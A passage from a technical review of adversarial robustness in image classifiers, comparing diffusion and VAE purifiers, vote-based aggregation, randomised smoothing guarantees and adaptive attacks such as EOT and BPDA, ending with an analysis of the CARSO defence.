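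After averaging, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was still almost 10 points lower with the purifier (86.14%) than without it (95.80%). Reducing the noise to about 26 steps raised clean accuracy to 93.09%, but lowered accuracy under an adaptive attack from 70.01% to 41.06%.

Yoon and colleagues also tested the purifier with the stronger noise on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C types of damage to CIFAR-10 pictures.

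| Damage | Without purifier | With purifier, ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (average of three kinds) | 42.37% | 84.68% |
| Glass blur | 50.41% | 66.19% |
| Defocus blur | 82.67% | 81.54% |
| Motion blur | 78.51% | 76.21% |
| Zoom blur | 79.38% | 78.13% |

Purification with averaging doubled accuracy on noisy pictures but slightly lowered it on three of the four blurs. Glass blur was the exception, probably because it also shuffles neighbouring pixels, which the purifier handles like noise. The table has no results for a single purified copy, so we can't tell how much the averaging contributed to the gains.

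Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training picture, was much more effective than purification. A classifier trained this way averaged 89.68% accuracy over the four blurs without a purifier, while the purifier with ten draws averaged 75.52%. Yoon and colleagues took the AugMix figure from other work, so the classifiers may not be identical, but the gap is large.

A purifier can fail on blur because it copies the blur from its input. DDA requires the output to share the input's coarse structure, and a setting called the scale factor determines how coarse that structure is. A higher factor lets the purifier change more of the image. Gao and colleagues varied the factor for glass blur and for shot noise, the grain in photographs taken in dim light. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on the purified copy alone, at the highest severity.

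| Scale factor | Glass blur | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 (the standard setting) | 12.0% | 48.7% |
| 8 | 19.7% | 40.4% |

Keeping a reconstruction close to the input helps with noise, because noise mostly affects fine detail and leaves the coarse structure reliable. If the input is blurred, a reconstruction that matches it closely will also be blurred, and this would happen in every reconstruction sampled.

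In *GDA*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024) also conclude that this kind of guidance handles only damage to fine detail. Their method combines the classifier's outputs during purification instead of after it. At each denoising step, it makes several altered versions of the current picture and averages the classifier's probabilities for them. It then adjusts the picture so that the average favours fewer classes, while other losses preserve the content and make the picture look more like a photograph.

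This changes the reconstruction itself, so it could in principle correct an error that every draw would otherwise share. Tsai and colleagues report gains of 4.4 to 5.0 points on ImageNet-C. But the program can also make the classifier more confident in a wrong answer.

### A vote with a guarantee

For one kind of vote, mathematicians can prove that a small enough perturbation won't change the result. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, restate the guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. No perturbation shorter than

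R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent and second most frequent answers. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal distribution function. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

The proof works because moving the input by a distance d moves every noisy copy by d, so the old and new distributions of copies overlap. The share of copies with answer A therefore stays at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). Suppose there are two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, A keeps its majority as long as d is below 0.64 (0.5 × 1.28). An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 brightness steps moves it a distance of 1.74, well beyond this limit.

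The guarantee covers the stability of the answer, not its correctness. If noise and blur make a classifier label 90% of the noisy copies of a dog picture "cat", the guarantee applies to "cat". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the answer is right and the guarantee reaches a given radius. The guarantee also holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because a program must estimate p_A and p_B from a limited number of noisy copies.

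DensePure adds a second vote inside the first. For each noisy copy, a diffusion model makes 40 draws of ten denoising steps each, and the majority label over these draws becomes that copy's answer. Xiao and colleagues prove that an ideal diffusion model would return the image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) exp(−‖x − a‖² / 2σ²),

where a is the input and p(x) is the density of clean images at x. The draws therefore favour images that are both common and close to the input, and the vote finds the class that most of them belong to.

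On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues compare DensePure with an earlier method by Carlini and colleagues, which denoises each copy in one step and has no inner vote. Both methods use the same diffusion model and classifier.

| Radius | One step, no inner vote | 40 draws with inner vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 47.0% | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | 31.0% | 42.2% |
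| 3.0 | 19.0% | 25.8% |

The gain is 2 points at radius 0, where the answer only has to be correct, and reaches 11 points at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, DensePure was slightly less accurate at radius 0 (87.6% against 88.0%) but gained 3 to 9 points at radii from 0.25 to 1. The inner vote therefore helped more by making correct answers stable than by producing new correct ones.

DensePure differs from the earlier method in both the number of denoising steps and the vote, but a further experiment separates their effects. More denoising steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without the vote. Xiao and colleagues suggest that extra steps improve the images but also add randomness, so a single reconstruction is more likely to show the wrong class. The dog-and-cat calculation gives the same result.

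The benefit also depended on the classifier. In a separate comparison at radius 0, DensePure raised accuracy from 77% to 80% for BEiT, a transformer pretrained on a larger image collection, and from 73% to 81% for a convolutional WideResNet trained only on ImageNet. One-step denoising returns blurred images, so a network trained mostly on sharp images may benefit more from sharp reconstructions.

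### How many draws are enough?

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten draws or so. Yoon and colleagues tried all three standard rules with different numbers of draws, and accuracy under attack rose until about ten draws and then stayed level. In DensePure, certified accuracy had almost levelled off at 40 draws. DensePure probably needs more draws because the guaranteed radius depends on how often the right answer wins, not just whether it wins.

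The variance formula predicts this pattern. Ten draws remove 90% of the part that averaging can remove, and 40 draws remove 97.5% but take four times as much computation. Pictures on which nearly all draws agree need only a few votes. On the rest, the draws are split almost evenly, and extra draws help about as often as they hurt.

The draws don't depend on each other, so a program with enough processors can run them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. DensePure with 40 draws of ten steps runs the denoising network 400 times for each noisy copy, while the one-step method runs it once. Xiao and colleagues list computing time as a limitation, and report that ten draws of two steps, or 20 runs, still give useful certified accuracy.

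Faster denoising is another way to fit more draws into the same time. Gao and colleagues cut DDA's time per picture from 13.5 to 2.4 seconds with a faster sampling method, but this lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 29.7% to 27.0%. Five fast draws would take slightly less time than one slow draw, and a vote over them might recover some of the lost accuracy.

On TextVQA, extra draws were a better use of time than extra denoising steps. A single draw lowered accuracy on clean images by almost the same amount with DC-4 as with DC-200, but it took 1.41 seconds with DC-4 and 63.70 seconds with DC-200. Twenty DC-4 draws, run one after another, take about 28 seconds, less than half as long as one DC-200 draw.

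## Does sampling protect against an attacker who knows the defence?

Sampling gives only partial protection against an attacker who knows the defence. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) tested a majority vote over ten copies purified by DiffPure, the diffusion purifier. The vote was right on 91% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 39% of attacked ones. Random draws make an attack slower to compute, but they have led several research teams to overestimate how robust a defence is.

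Researchers knew long before diffusion models that purifiers could be attacked. In 2015, Gu and Rigazio placed a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier and found that it removed much of the perturbation from images designed to fool the classifier alone. But when they attacked both networks together, they could cause an error with smaller changes than the classifier alone had required. Two networks in sequence can be attacked as one longer network, and training the first on random noise gives little protection against a carefully chosen pattern.

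An adaptive evaluation treats the purifier, the classifier and the aggregation rule as one function and computes how that function's output changes with each pixel of the original input.

### Averaging gradients over draws

When the purifier is random, the gradient changes from draw to draw. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker purifies the current picture m times and averages the gradients:

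average gradient = (1/m) Σ ∇L(f(rⱼ), y).

Here rⱼ is draw j, f is the classifier, y is the correct class, L measures the classifier's error, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input picture. The attacker follows this average instead of the gradient from a single draw.

Suppose that raising one pixel value increases the error by 1 unit on average, but the effect varies between draws with a standard deviation of 5 units. With one draw, the attacker picks the right direction 58% of the time. This rises to 81% with 20 draws and 98% with 100. Even 58% is useful to an attacker who takes hundreds of steps, because the mistakes partly cancel across steps.

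For this reason, some random defences fail even when the attacker does no averaging. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) retested five defences that other researchers had broken with EOT, using only one draw per step and adjusting the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96 to 100% of the pictures. Against a defence that randomly rescales the picture, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack.

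Averaging over several draws per step helped the attacker when the randomness was stronger. Against randomised smoothing with a noise level of σ = 0.5, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws each made the classifier choose the attacker's target class for 40.3% of the pictures. An attack using 1,000 steps with one draw each took the same amount of computation and succeeded for 34.8%. An evaluation of a random defence should therefore try several combinations of steps and draws.

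### A vote can cancel the effect of the noise

Gao and colleagues also argue that random defences lose their protection as the classifier learns to handle the randomness. In their model, an image is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of x, and the attacker can shift x by up to ε.

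The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. This makes many pictures of the second class look like the first until the classifier subtracts the mean. Clean accuracy is then Φ(1/√(1 + σ²)), and accuracy under attack is Φ((1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²)). A majority vote over many draws cancels the remaining noise, so both accuracies are the same as with no defence. The table shows the values for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

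| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random shift | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Random shift, adapted classifier | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Random shift, adapted classifier, vote | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Fewer pictures survive the attack with the random shift than without a defence (middle column). Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share in the last column, which rises only because the noise already causes errors on many of the pictures that an attacker could have changed.

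This model leaves out denoising, so a purifier that removes part of the perturbation could do better. The same pattern appears in experiments with BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations to each picture. Gao and colleagues took a majority vote over 500 predictions on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training the classifier on transformed pictures raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack then succeeded almost every time. Training a classifier on a purifier's reconstructions could also make it easier to attack.

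### Diffusion purifiers with better gradients

Diffusion purifiers are harder to evaluate because they use many denoising steps. Computing an exact gradient in the usual way requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than most graphics processors have. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty of measuring their robustness to this memory requirement and to their randomness.

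Early tests therefore used approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues computed DiffPure's gradients with the adjoint method, which relies on a numerical solver and can be inaccurate. Other teams used BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier left the picture unchanged. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) got a better approximation by removing the same amount of noise in fewer steps and computing gradients through this shorter process. They then tested the resulting pictures on the full defence.

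Their attack on CIFAR-10 took 200 steps and averaged 20 draws per step. The table compares it with BPDA. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input, and ADP is the purifier by Yoon and colleagues. The table gives the more successful version where an attack with direct gradients had two.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Robust accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
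| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

With the adjoint method, DiffPure scored 74.38%, still almost 28 points too high. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.60% even with the better gradients. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) later computed full gradients and measured 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's result.

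BPDA does poorly here because it wrongly assumes that the purifier's output is close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers on clean pictures and finds that this holds for JPEG compression and Gaussian filters, but that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. A gradient that ignores those changes often points in the wrong direction.

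A weak attack can also lead a designer to choose the wrong defence. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with two kinds of guidance that keep the output similar to the input, one using squared error and the other using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Robust accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
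| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

SSIM guidance removes most of the protection against the stronger attack. Keeping the reconstruction faithful also keeps the perturbation, as happened with the VAE on face photographs. This weakness does not show under BPDA, where the three versions look equally robust and SSIM seems the best choice because of its clean accuracy.

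Lee and Kim combined up to 40 purification runs per picture. At a diffusion time of 0.2, this raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points but left robust accuracy about the same. An attacker who averages gradients looks for a change that causes the same error in most runs, and a vote can't remove that error.

Adding a purifier can also weaken a classifier that is already robust. On its own, an adversarially trained classifier scored 69.03% under attack. It scored 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier, and 52.97% when the purifier used twice as many noising steps. These results resemble Gu and Rigazio's, although part of the drop may come from the blur and invented detail in the reconstructions.

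Lee and Kim's own purifier did better than DiffPure. It purifies each picture eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, compared with 66.01% for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. On ImageNet it scored 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network, but the attack on the purifier took only 20 steps there.

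### One draw, the worst of ten, or a majority

Kassis and colleagues found further errors in the code earlier studies used to compute gradients. Rounding made some programs recompute the denoising steps at slightly different times, and programs for guided purifiers ignored the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance. Many attacks also averaged too few draws.

Kassis and colleagues also criticise how earlier studies counted successes. Most purified the final attacked picture only once, which gives a noisy estimate because another draw might give a different answer. They report two other measures. The first counts a picture as robust only if the classifier is right on every draw, and the second only if the majority vote is right. They used ten draws on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, with 256 pictures from each. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness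 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

| Images and purifier | Classifier | Clean accuracy, vote | Robust on every draw | Robust by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.02% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | DeiT-S | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% |

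The gap between the last two columns overstates what voting adds to a single draw. If every draw of every picture independently had an 84% chance of being classified correctly, all ten draws of a picture would be correct only 17% of the time. In a separate test that purified the final picture once, DiffPure scored 48.05%, but that attack took only 10 steps instead of up to 100, so the results don't show how much better a vote is than one draw under the same attack.

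Counting every draw makes sense when an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly, for example to a spam filter. If 10% of draws lead to an error, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A vote over nine independent draws would fail less than 0.1% of the time, so sampling helps against perturbations that work on only a few draws.

In the DiffPure test on CIFAR-10, though, the vote was wrong on about 61% of the attacked pictures, so most draws for those pictures must have gone wrong together. Kassis and colleagues' explanation is that the perturbation makes images of a wrong class more probable in every draw. The purifier's denoiser is itself a neural network, and they prove that an attack with exact gradients steers what it generates. The attacker can therefore exploit the purifier as well as the classifier, even though diffusion purifiers are supposed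 to prevent this by returning natural images whatever the input.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger votes help. Kassis and colleagues report that more draws make diffusion purifiers more robust, whereas Lee and Kim saw no clear gain with up to 40 draws. The two studies used different attacks and purifier settings. Neither result means that a larger vote restores the accuracy lost to the attack.

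Robustness to small changes in pixel values is also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. Kassis and colleagues tested perturbations that vary gradually across the picture, because a purifier's noise hides fine patterns more easily than coarse ones. They limited the perceptual difference, measured by LPIPS, instead of the change to each pixel. Accuracy was at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 draws, and at most 0.39% on ImageNet with a vote over eight. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the size limits differ, but they show that an evaluation with only one kind of limit can miss a serious weakness.

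The missing guidance gradients had their largest effect on MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. An error in the evaluation code had caused gradient masking, because without the guidance gradients the attack had almost no gradient to follow. With them, accuracy fell to 25.78% for a majority vote.

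### When the aggregation rule masks the gradient

The rule that combines the outputs can also mask the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, copies a picture at several resolutions, adds noise to each copy, and passes the copies through one network together. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them.

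CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all the logits in that layer, so the layer's top class scores 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score in any layer from all of that class's scores. The final score of a class is its third-highest resulting score across the layers, and CrossMax predicts the class with the highest final score.

For example, suppose three layers give "dog" and "cat" the logits (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The first step turns these into (0, −1), (0, −1) and (−3, 0). The second step changes nothing, because each class already has a highest score of 0. Since there are only three layers, we use each class's second-highest score as its final score instead of its third-highest. "Dog" gets 0 and "cat" gets −1, so "dog" wins. Averaging the original logits would have given "cat", because of the third layer's extreme logit.

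The same property makes the rule hard to attack with gradients. In this example, a small change to the picture leaves the dog's score at exactly 0, and the cat's score depends on only one or two of the layers. The attacker therefore can't use the gradient to work out how to change the other layers.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence with its published code. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10. The original paper claims 72% for larger models trained for longer.

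Zhang and colleagues ran two checks, which suggested that these figures were too high. First, they plotted the classifier's error for many small changes to a picture. The surface was full of sharp spikes, which trap an attack that follows the slope, but it became much smoother when they fixed the random numbers or averaged over them. Second, they retrained the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failure to find one did not show that none existed.

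They then replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, computed perturbations against this simpler version, and tested the attacked pictures on the real defence. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test pictures, averaged over ten runs, as they added the improvements one by one.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
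| Computed against the plain mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 21 points, more than any other single change. Combining this attack with a second one lowered accuracy slightly further, to 10.9%. CrossMax had mostly obscured the gradient rather than made the classification more robust. Any unusual aggregation rule, including the double exponential in CARSO, needs the same test.

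Zhang and colleagues had to correct their own work too. Their first version ran several attacks in succession and measured the size limit from the previous attack's output instead of the original picture, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. The new procedure saves the attacked pictures to disk, and a separate program evaluates them against the original defence and data.

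Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that strong attacks on their defence produced recognisable features of the target class, such as parts of a cat. Attacks on robust classifiers often produce such features, but the corrected results show that attacks on a classifier with little robustness can produce them too.

### A denoiser that passes the standard tests

Gradient masking can occur even when every part of the defence has a well-defined gradient. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a classifier whose weights they left unchanged. The denoiser has a skip connection, a direct path from its input to its output. Engineers commonly use such connections to help gradients pass through a network.

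Boytsov and colleagues trained the denoiser on attacked pictures for at most one epoch, with extremely small changes to the weights. Clean accuracy stayed the same, and a 50-step gradient attack with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points. Yet a variant of BPDA succeeded almost every time, probably because such brief training produces a denoiser that hardly alters the picture. An evaluation should include both exact and approximate gradients, since the better choice depends on the purifier.

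Attacks that use no gradients can also expose masking. They try many small changes and keep those that lower the classifier's confidence in the right class, but random outputs disrupt this search. Boytsov and colleagues built three models with such denoisers and picked one at random for every prediction. On CIFAR-10, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the combination scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

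AutoAttack warns users when it detects a random defence and suggests a special version for testing it. Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss, and the special version contains only gradient attacks, which gradient masking can defeat. Sampling and gradient masking together can therefore hide a weakness that tests for either one alone would find.

### How much of the protection is randomness?

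Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, attribute much of a diffusion purifier's robustness to randomness. They tested this by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) report in *PurSAMERE* that robust accuracy in this test fell to 16.8% for a purifier that adds fresh noise at every denoising step and to 4.98% for one that adds noise only at the start. Clean accuracy was 86 to 88%.

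Real attackers rarely know the random numbers, because the defender can draw new ones after receiving the picture, but they would know them if the program reused a predictable seed. The test mainly shows that denoising by itself removes too little of a perturbation designed for one draw. Much of the protection comes from the attacker having to find a perturbation that works for many draws.

Randomness also adds less robustness when the attacker averages over it. Li and colleagues compared the same two kinds of denoising with 100 steps, without revealing the random numbers to the attacker. Robust accuracy was 45.83% with fresh noise at every step and 41.21% with noise only at the start. The extra randomness therefore raised robust accuracy by almost 5 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3, from 93.50% to 90.49%.

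Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that training can replace some of the randomness. After additional training with a method called ADDT, the purifier that adds noise only at the start scored 39.16% even when the attacker knew that noise. The other purifier barely improved, to 17.09%.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that a purifier should be deterministic. Their method, PurSAMERE, searches near the input for a picture that a denoiser can restore well after noise has covered it. It minimises

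R(x) = (1/σ²) E‖x − D(x + σξ)‖²,

where x is the candidate picture, ξ is random noise, σ its strength, and D the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture. R tends to be small for pictures that resemble the training data. The search also prefers pictures whose neighbours have a low R, because an isolated low value may be an error of the denoiser. The program uses the same noise patterns every time, so each input always gives the same result.

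This makes evaluation simpler, since one run gives the defence's actual answer and the attacker doesn't need to average over draws. It also means that submitting the same picture again doesn't help the attacker. But once an attacker finds a perturbation that works, it works every time.

The next table gives PurSAMERE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three limits on the distance between the purified picture and the input. An attacker who changes every value by 8 brightness steps moves the picture by 1.74 on the same scale. The classifier was trained on a mix of original and purified pictures.

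| Search limit | Clean | Attack on the classifier alone | BPDA, with known noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

A wider search lowers clean accuracy and improves robustness, much as adding more noise does in DiffPure. Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE's best robust accuracy, 69.08%, with the 39.16% from Liu and colleagues' test. But Hoang and colleagues attacked PurSAMERE only with BPDA, whereas Liu and colleagues describe computing exact gradients, so the two figures probably come from attacks of different strength.

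Hoang and colleagues also ran BPDA for 200 steps instead of 20, on 1,000 pictures, and accuracy was still 67.9%. But BPDA's gradient ignores the purifier, which more steps can't correct, and PurSAMERE may move a picture farther than the attacker did. DiffPure scored over 80% under BPDA before Lee and Kim computed gradients through the purification. PurSAMERE needs the same test before its 69% can count as evidence that deterministic purification is safer than sampling.

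## How does CARSO use sampling and aggregation, and how strong is its evidence?

CARSO classifies eight reconstructions of each image and combines the results with an unusual rule. When its developers tested it on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 67.73% to 76.13% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.16% to 86.86%. But when they replaced the rule with an ordinary average, robust accuracy fell below 1%. The published tests don't show whether the rule makes the classification more robust or masks the gradient.

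Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi (2023) describe CARSO's design and tests in *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2025 as *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness*.

### From activations to eight reconstructions

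The classifier is a WideResNet-28-10 that other researchers had already trained on attacked pictures, and its weights stay fixed. The purifier is a conditional VAE, which means that its decoder receives extra information along with the random code. Here the extra information comes from the classifier's activations, the outputs of its inner layers. CARSO labels a CIFAR-10 picture in five steps:

1. The classifier processes the suspect picture, and the program records the outputs of 26 of its layers.
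2. A small convolutional network for each of these layers compresses its output, and a final layer merges the results into 512 numbers.
3. The program picks 128 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder turns them and the 512 numbers into a picture. It repeats this step with new random numbers until it has eight pictures.
4. The same classifier computes logits for each of the eight pictures.
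5. The aggregation rule combines the eight sets of logits into one decision.

CARSO discards the VAE's encoder after training, unlike an ordinary VAE purifier, so its random numbers contain no information about the picture. The decoder gets all of that information from the 512 numbers, which are the same in every draw. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, six times as many, so some detail is bound to be missing from all eight reconstructions.

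The decoder may also add a checkerboard pattern to every purified copy. Four of its five transposed convolutions use patches three pixels wide that start two pixels apart, so the patches overlap unevenly, which Odena and colleagues say causes such patterns.

Ballarin and colleagues use activations because an adversarial perturbation grows as it passes through the classifier, which should make its effects easier to detect in the inner layers than in the picture. The classifier computes the activations from the picture, so they can't contain information that the picture lacks, but they may make an attack easier to recognise.

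Ballarin and colleagues chose a VAE, despite its weakness with complex pictures, because an attacker can compute exact gradients through its decoder. This makes the defence easier to test than a diffusion purifier.

### Training the purifier

To train the purifier, the program attacks the classifier, records its activations on the attacked pictures, and trains the VAE to reconstruct the clean originals. Training also uses clean pictures. The attacks take either one step or 40 steps, and can change each colour value by up to 4 or 8 brightness levels.

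Ballarin and colleagues chose this mixture after preliminary tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. When they trained the purifier only on pictures from the 40-step attack, clean accuracy was poor, and the system remained vulnerable to one-step attacks and to smaller perturbations. They also mixed attacks within each training batch, because single-attack batches gave weaker protection.

All of these attacks target the classifier alone, so the purifier never trains on the perturbations an adaptive attacker would use, which are designed to mislead the purifier and classifier together.

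### The reported gains

Ballarin and colleagues tested CARSO on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of images 64 pixels wide. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which runs two gradient attacks of 100 steps each and averages 20 gradients per step. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 brightness levels. The last column gives CARSO's robust accuracy divided by its clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that survived the attack.

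| Test set | Classifier alone: clean / robust | CARSO: clean / robust | Share surviving, classifier alone | Share surviving, CARSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% / 67.73% | 86.86% / 76.13% | 73% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% / 39.18% | 68.06% / 66.65% | 53% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 65.19% / 31.30% | 56.32% / 53.56% | 48% | 95% |

CARSO lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10, 5.8 on CIFAR-100 and 8.9 on TinyImageNet-200. The loss on TinyImageNet-200 may be larger partly because of stronger compression, as the purifier reduces the activations to 768 numbers for a picture with 12,288 colour values.

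On CIFAR-100, CARSO's robust accuracy is 24 points higher than the best result the paper lists for adversarial training alone (42.67%). On CIFAR-10, the lead over the best adversarially trained network is only 2.4 points, but that network is about four times as large as CARSO's classifier.

CARSO also raised robust accuracy when Ballarin and colleagues used weaker classifiers. With one of them, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.75% to 70.70%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.33% to 81.52%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of weights.

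The shares in the last two columns are harder to explain. For the classifier alone, a smaller share of correct answers remain correct under attack as the task gets harder, as expected with more similar classes to confuse. With CARSO, the share is larger on the two harder test sets than on CIFAR-10. This is stranger because the purifier trained on the smallest proportion of attacked pictures appears to resist attacks better than the one trained on the largest. Attacked pictures made up half of each training batch for CIFAR-10, 15% for CIFAR-100 and only 1% for TinyImageNet-200.

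### Does adversarial training help with blur?

An adversarially trained classifier may tolerate a VAE's blur better than an ordinary one. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 brightness steps can erase stripes that differ from their average by up to 8 steps, or draw such stripes on a plain surface. A classifier that relies on patterns this faint makes many errors during adversarial training and has to learn to use stronger ones. Much of the texture that blur removes is this faint, so blur should lower an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy less than an ordinary one's.

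Ballarin and colleagues don't measure blur, so they don't test this explanation directly. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which they replaced the adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one, separately for each of its two tasks (supplying activations to the purifier and labelling the reconstructions).

| Supplies activations | Labels reconstructions | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | CIFAR-100: clean / robust |
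|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 73.14% / 70.70% | 43.95% / 40.32% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 67.43% / below 70.70% | 43.73% / below 40.32% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 88.92% / 79.75% | 68.76% / 67.16% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 86.86% / 76.13% | 68.06% / 66.65% |

With ordinary activations, replacing only the ordinary classifier that labels the reconstructions with an adversarially trained one raised clean accuracy by almost 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on original pictures. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scored 94.78% on CIFAR-10 in Chen and Lu's tests, compared with 92.16% for the adversarially trained one here. Reconstruction therefore lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 22 points and the adversarially trained network's by only about 3. On CIFAR-100, the losses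 were about 38 and 5 points.

These results fit the explanation, but the reconstructions contain noise as well as blur, and adversarial training could help with either. The training pictures may matter too. According to Ballarin and colleagues, recent adversarial training methods, including the ones that produced their classifiers, add synthetic pictures to the training set. A network that has seen many generated pictures might handle reconstructions better even without training on attacks. To separate these effects, one could train classifiers on the same pictures, with and without attacks, and test them on originals with increasing blur.

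The source of the activations mattered less. On CIFAR-10, activations from an ordinary network gave slightly better clean accuracy than those from an adversarially trained one, perhaps because the ordinary network retains more fine detail for the purifier to use. Ballarin and colleagues still chose the adversarially trained network for both tasks because it gave the best robust accuracy on TinyImageNet-200 (53.56% against 52.81%).

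The first row of the table gives reason to doubt the results. Neither classifier in that version was adversarially trained, yet the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.4 points. That version's robust accuracy, 70.70%, is also higher than that of the adversarially trained classifier without a purifier. If these figures are right, a small VAE and an aggregation rule protect an ordinary classifier better than adversarial training does.

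### The double-exponential rule

CARSO's rule gives class c the probability

P_c = (1/Z) × exp(exp(z_c(r₁))) × … × exp(exp(z_c(r₈))),

where z_c(rᵢ) is the logit of class c on draw i, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying exponentials is the same as adding their exponents, so the rule simplifies to

P_c = exp(S_c) / Z, with S_c = Σ exp(z_c(rᵢ)).

The winner is the class with the largest S. Dividing every class by the same Z can't change which one that is.

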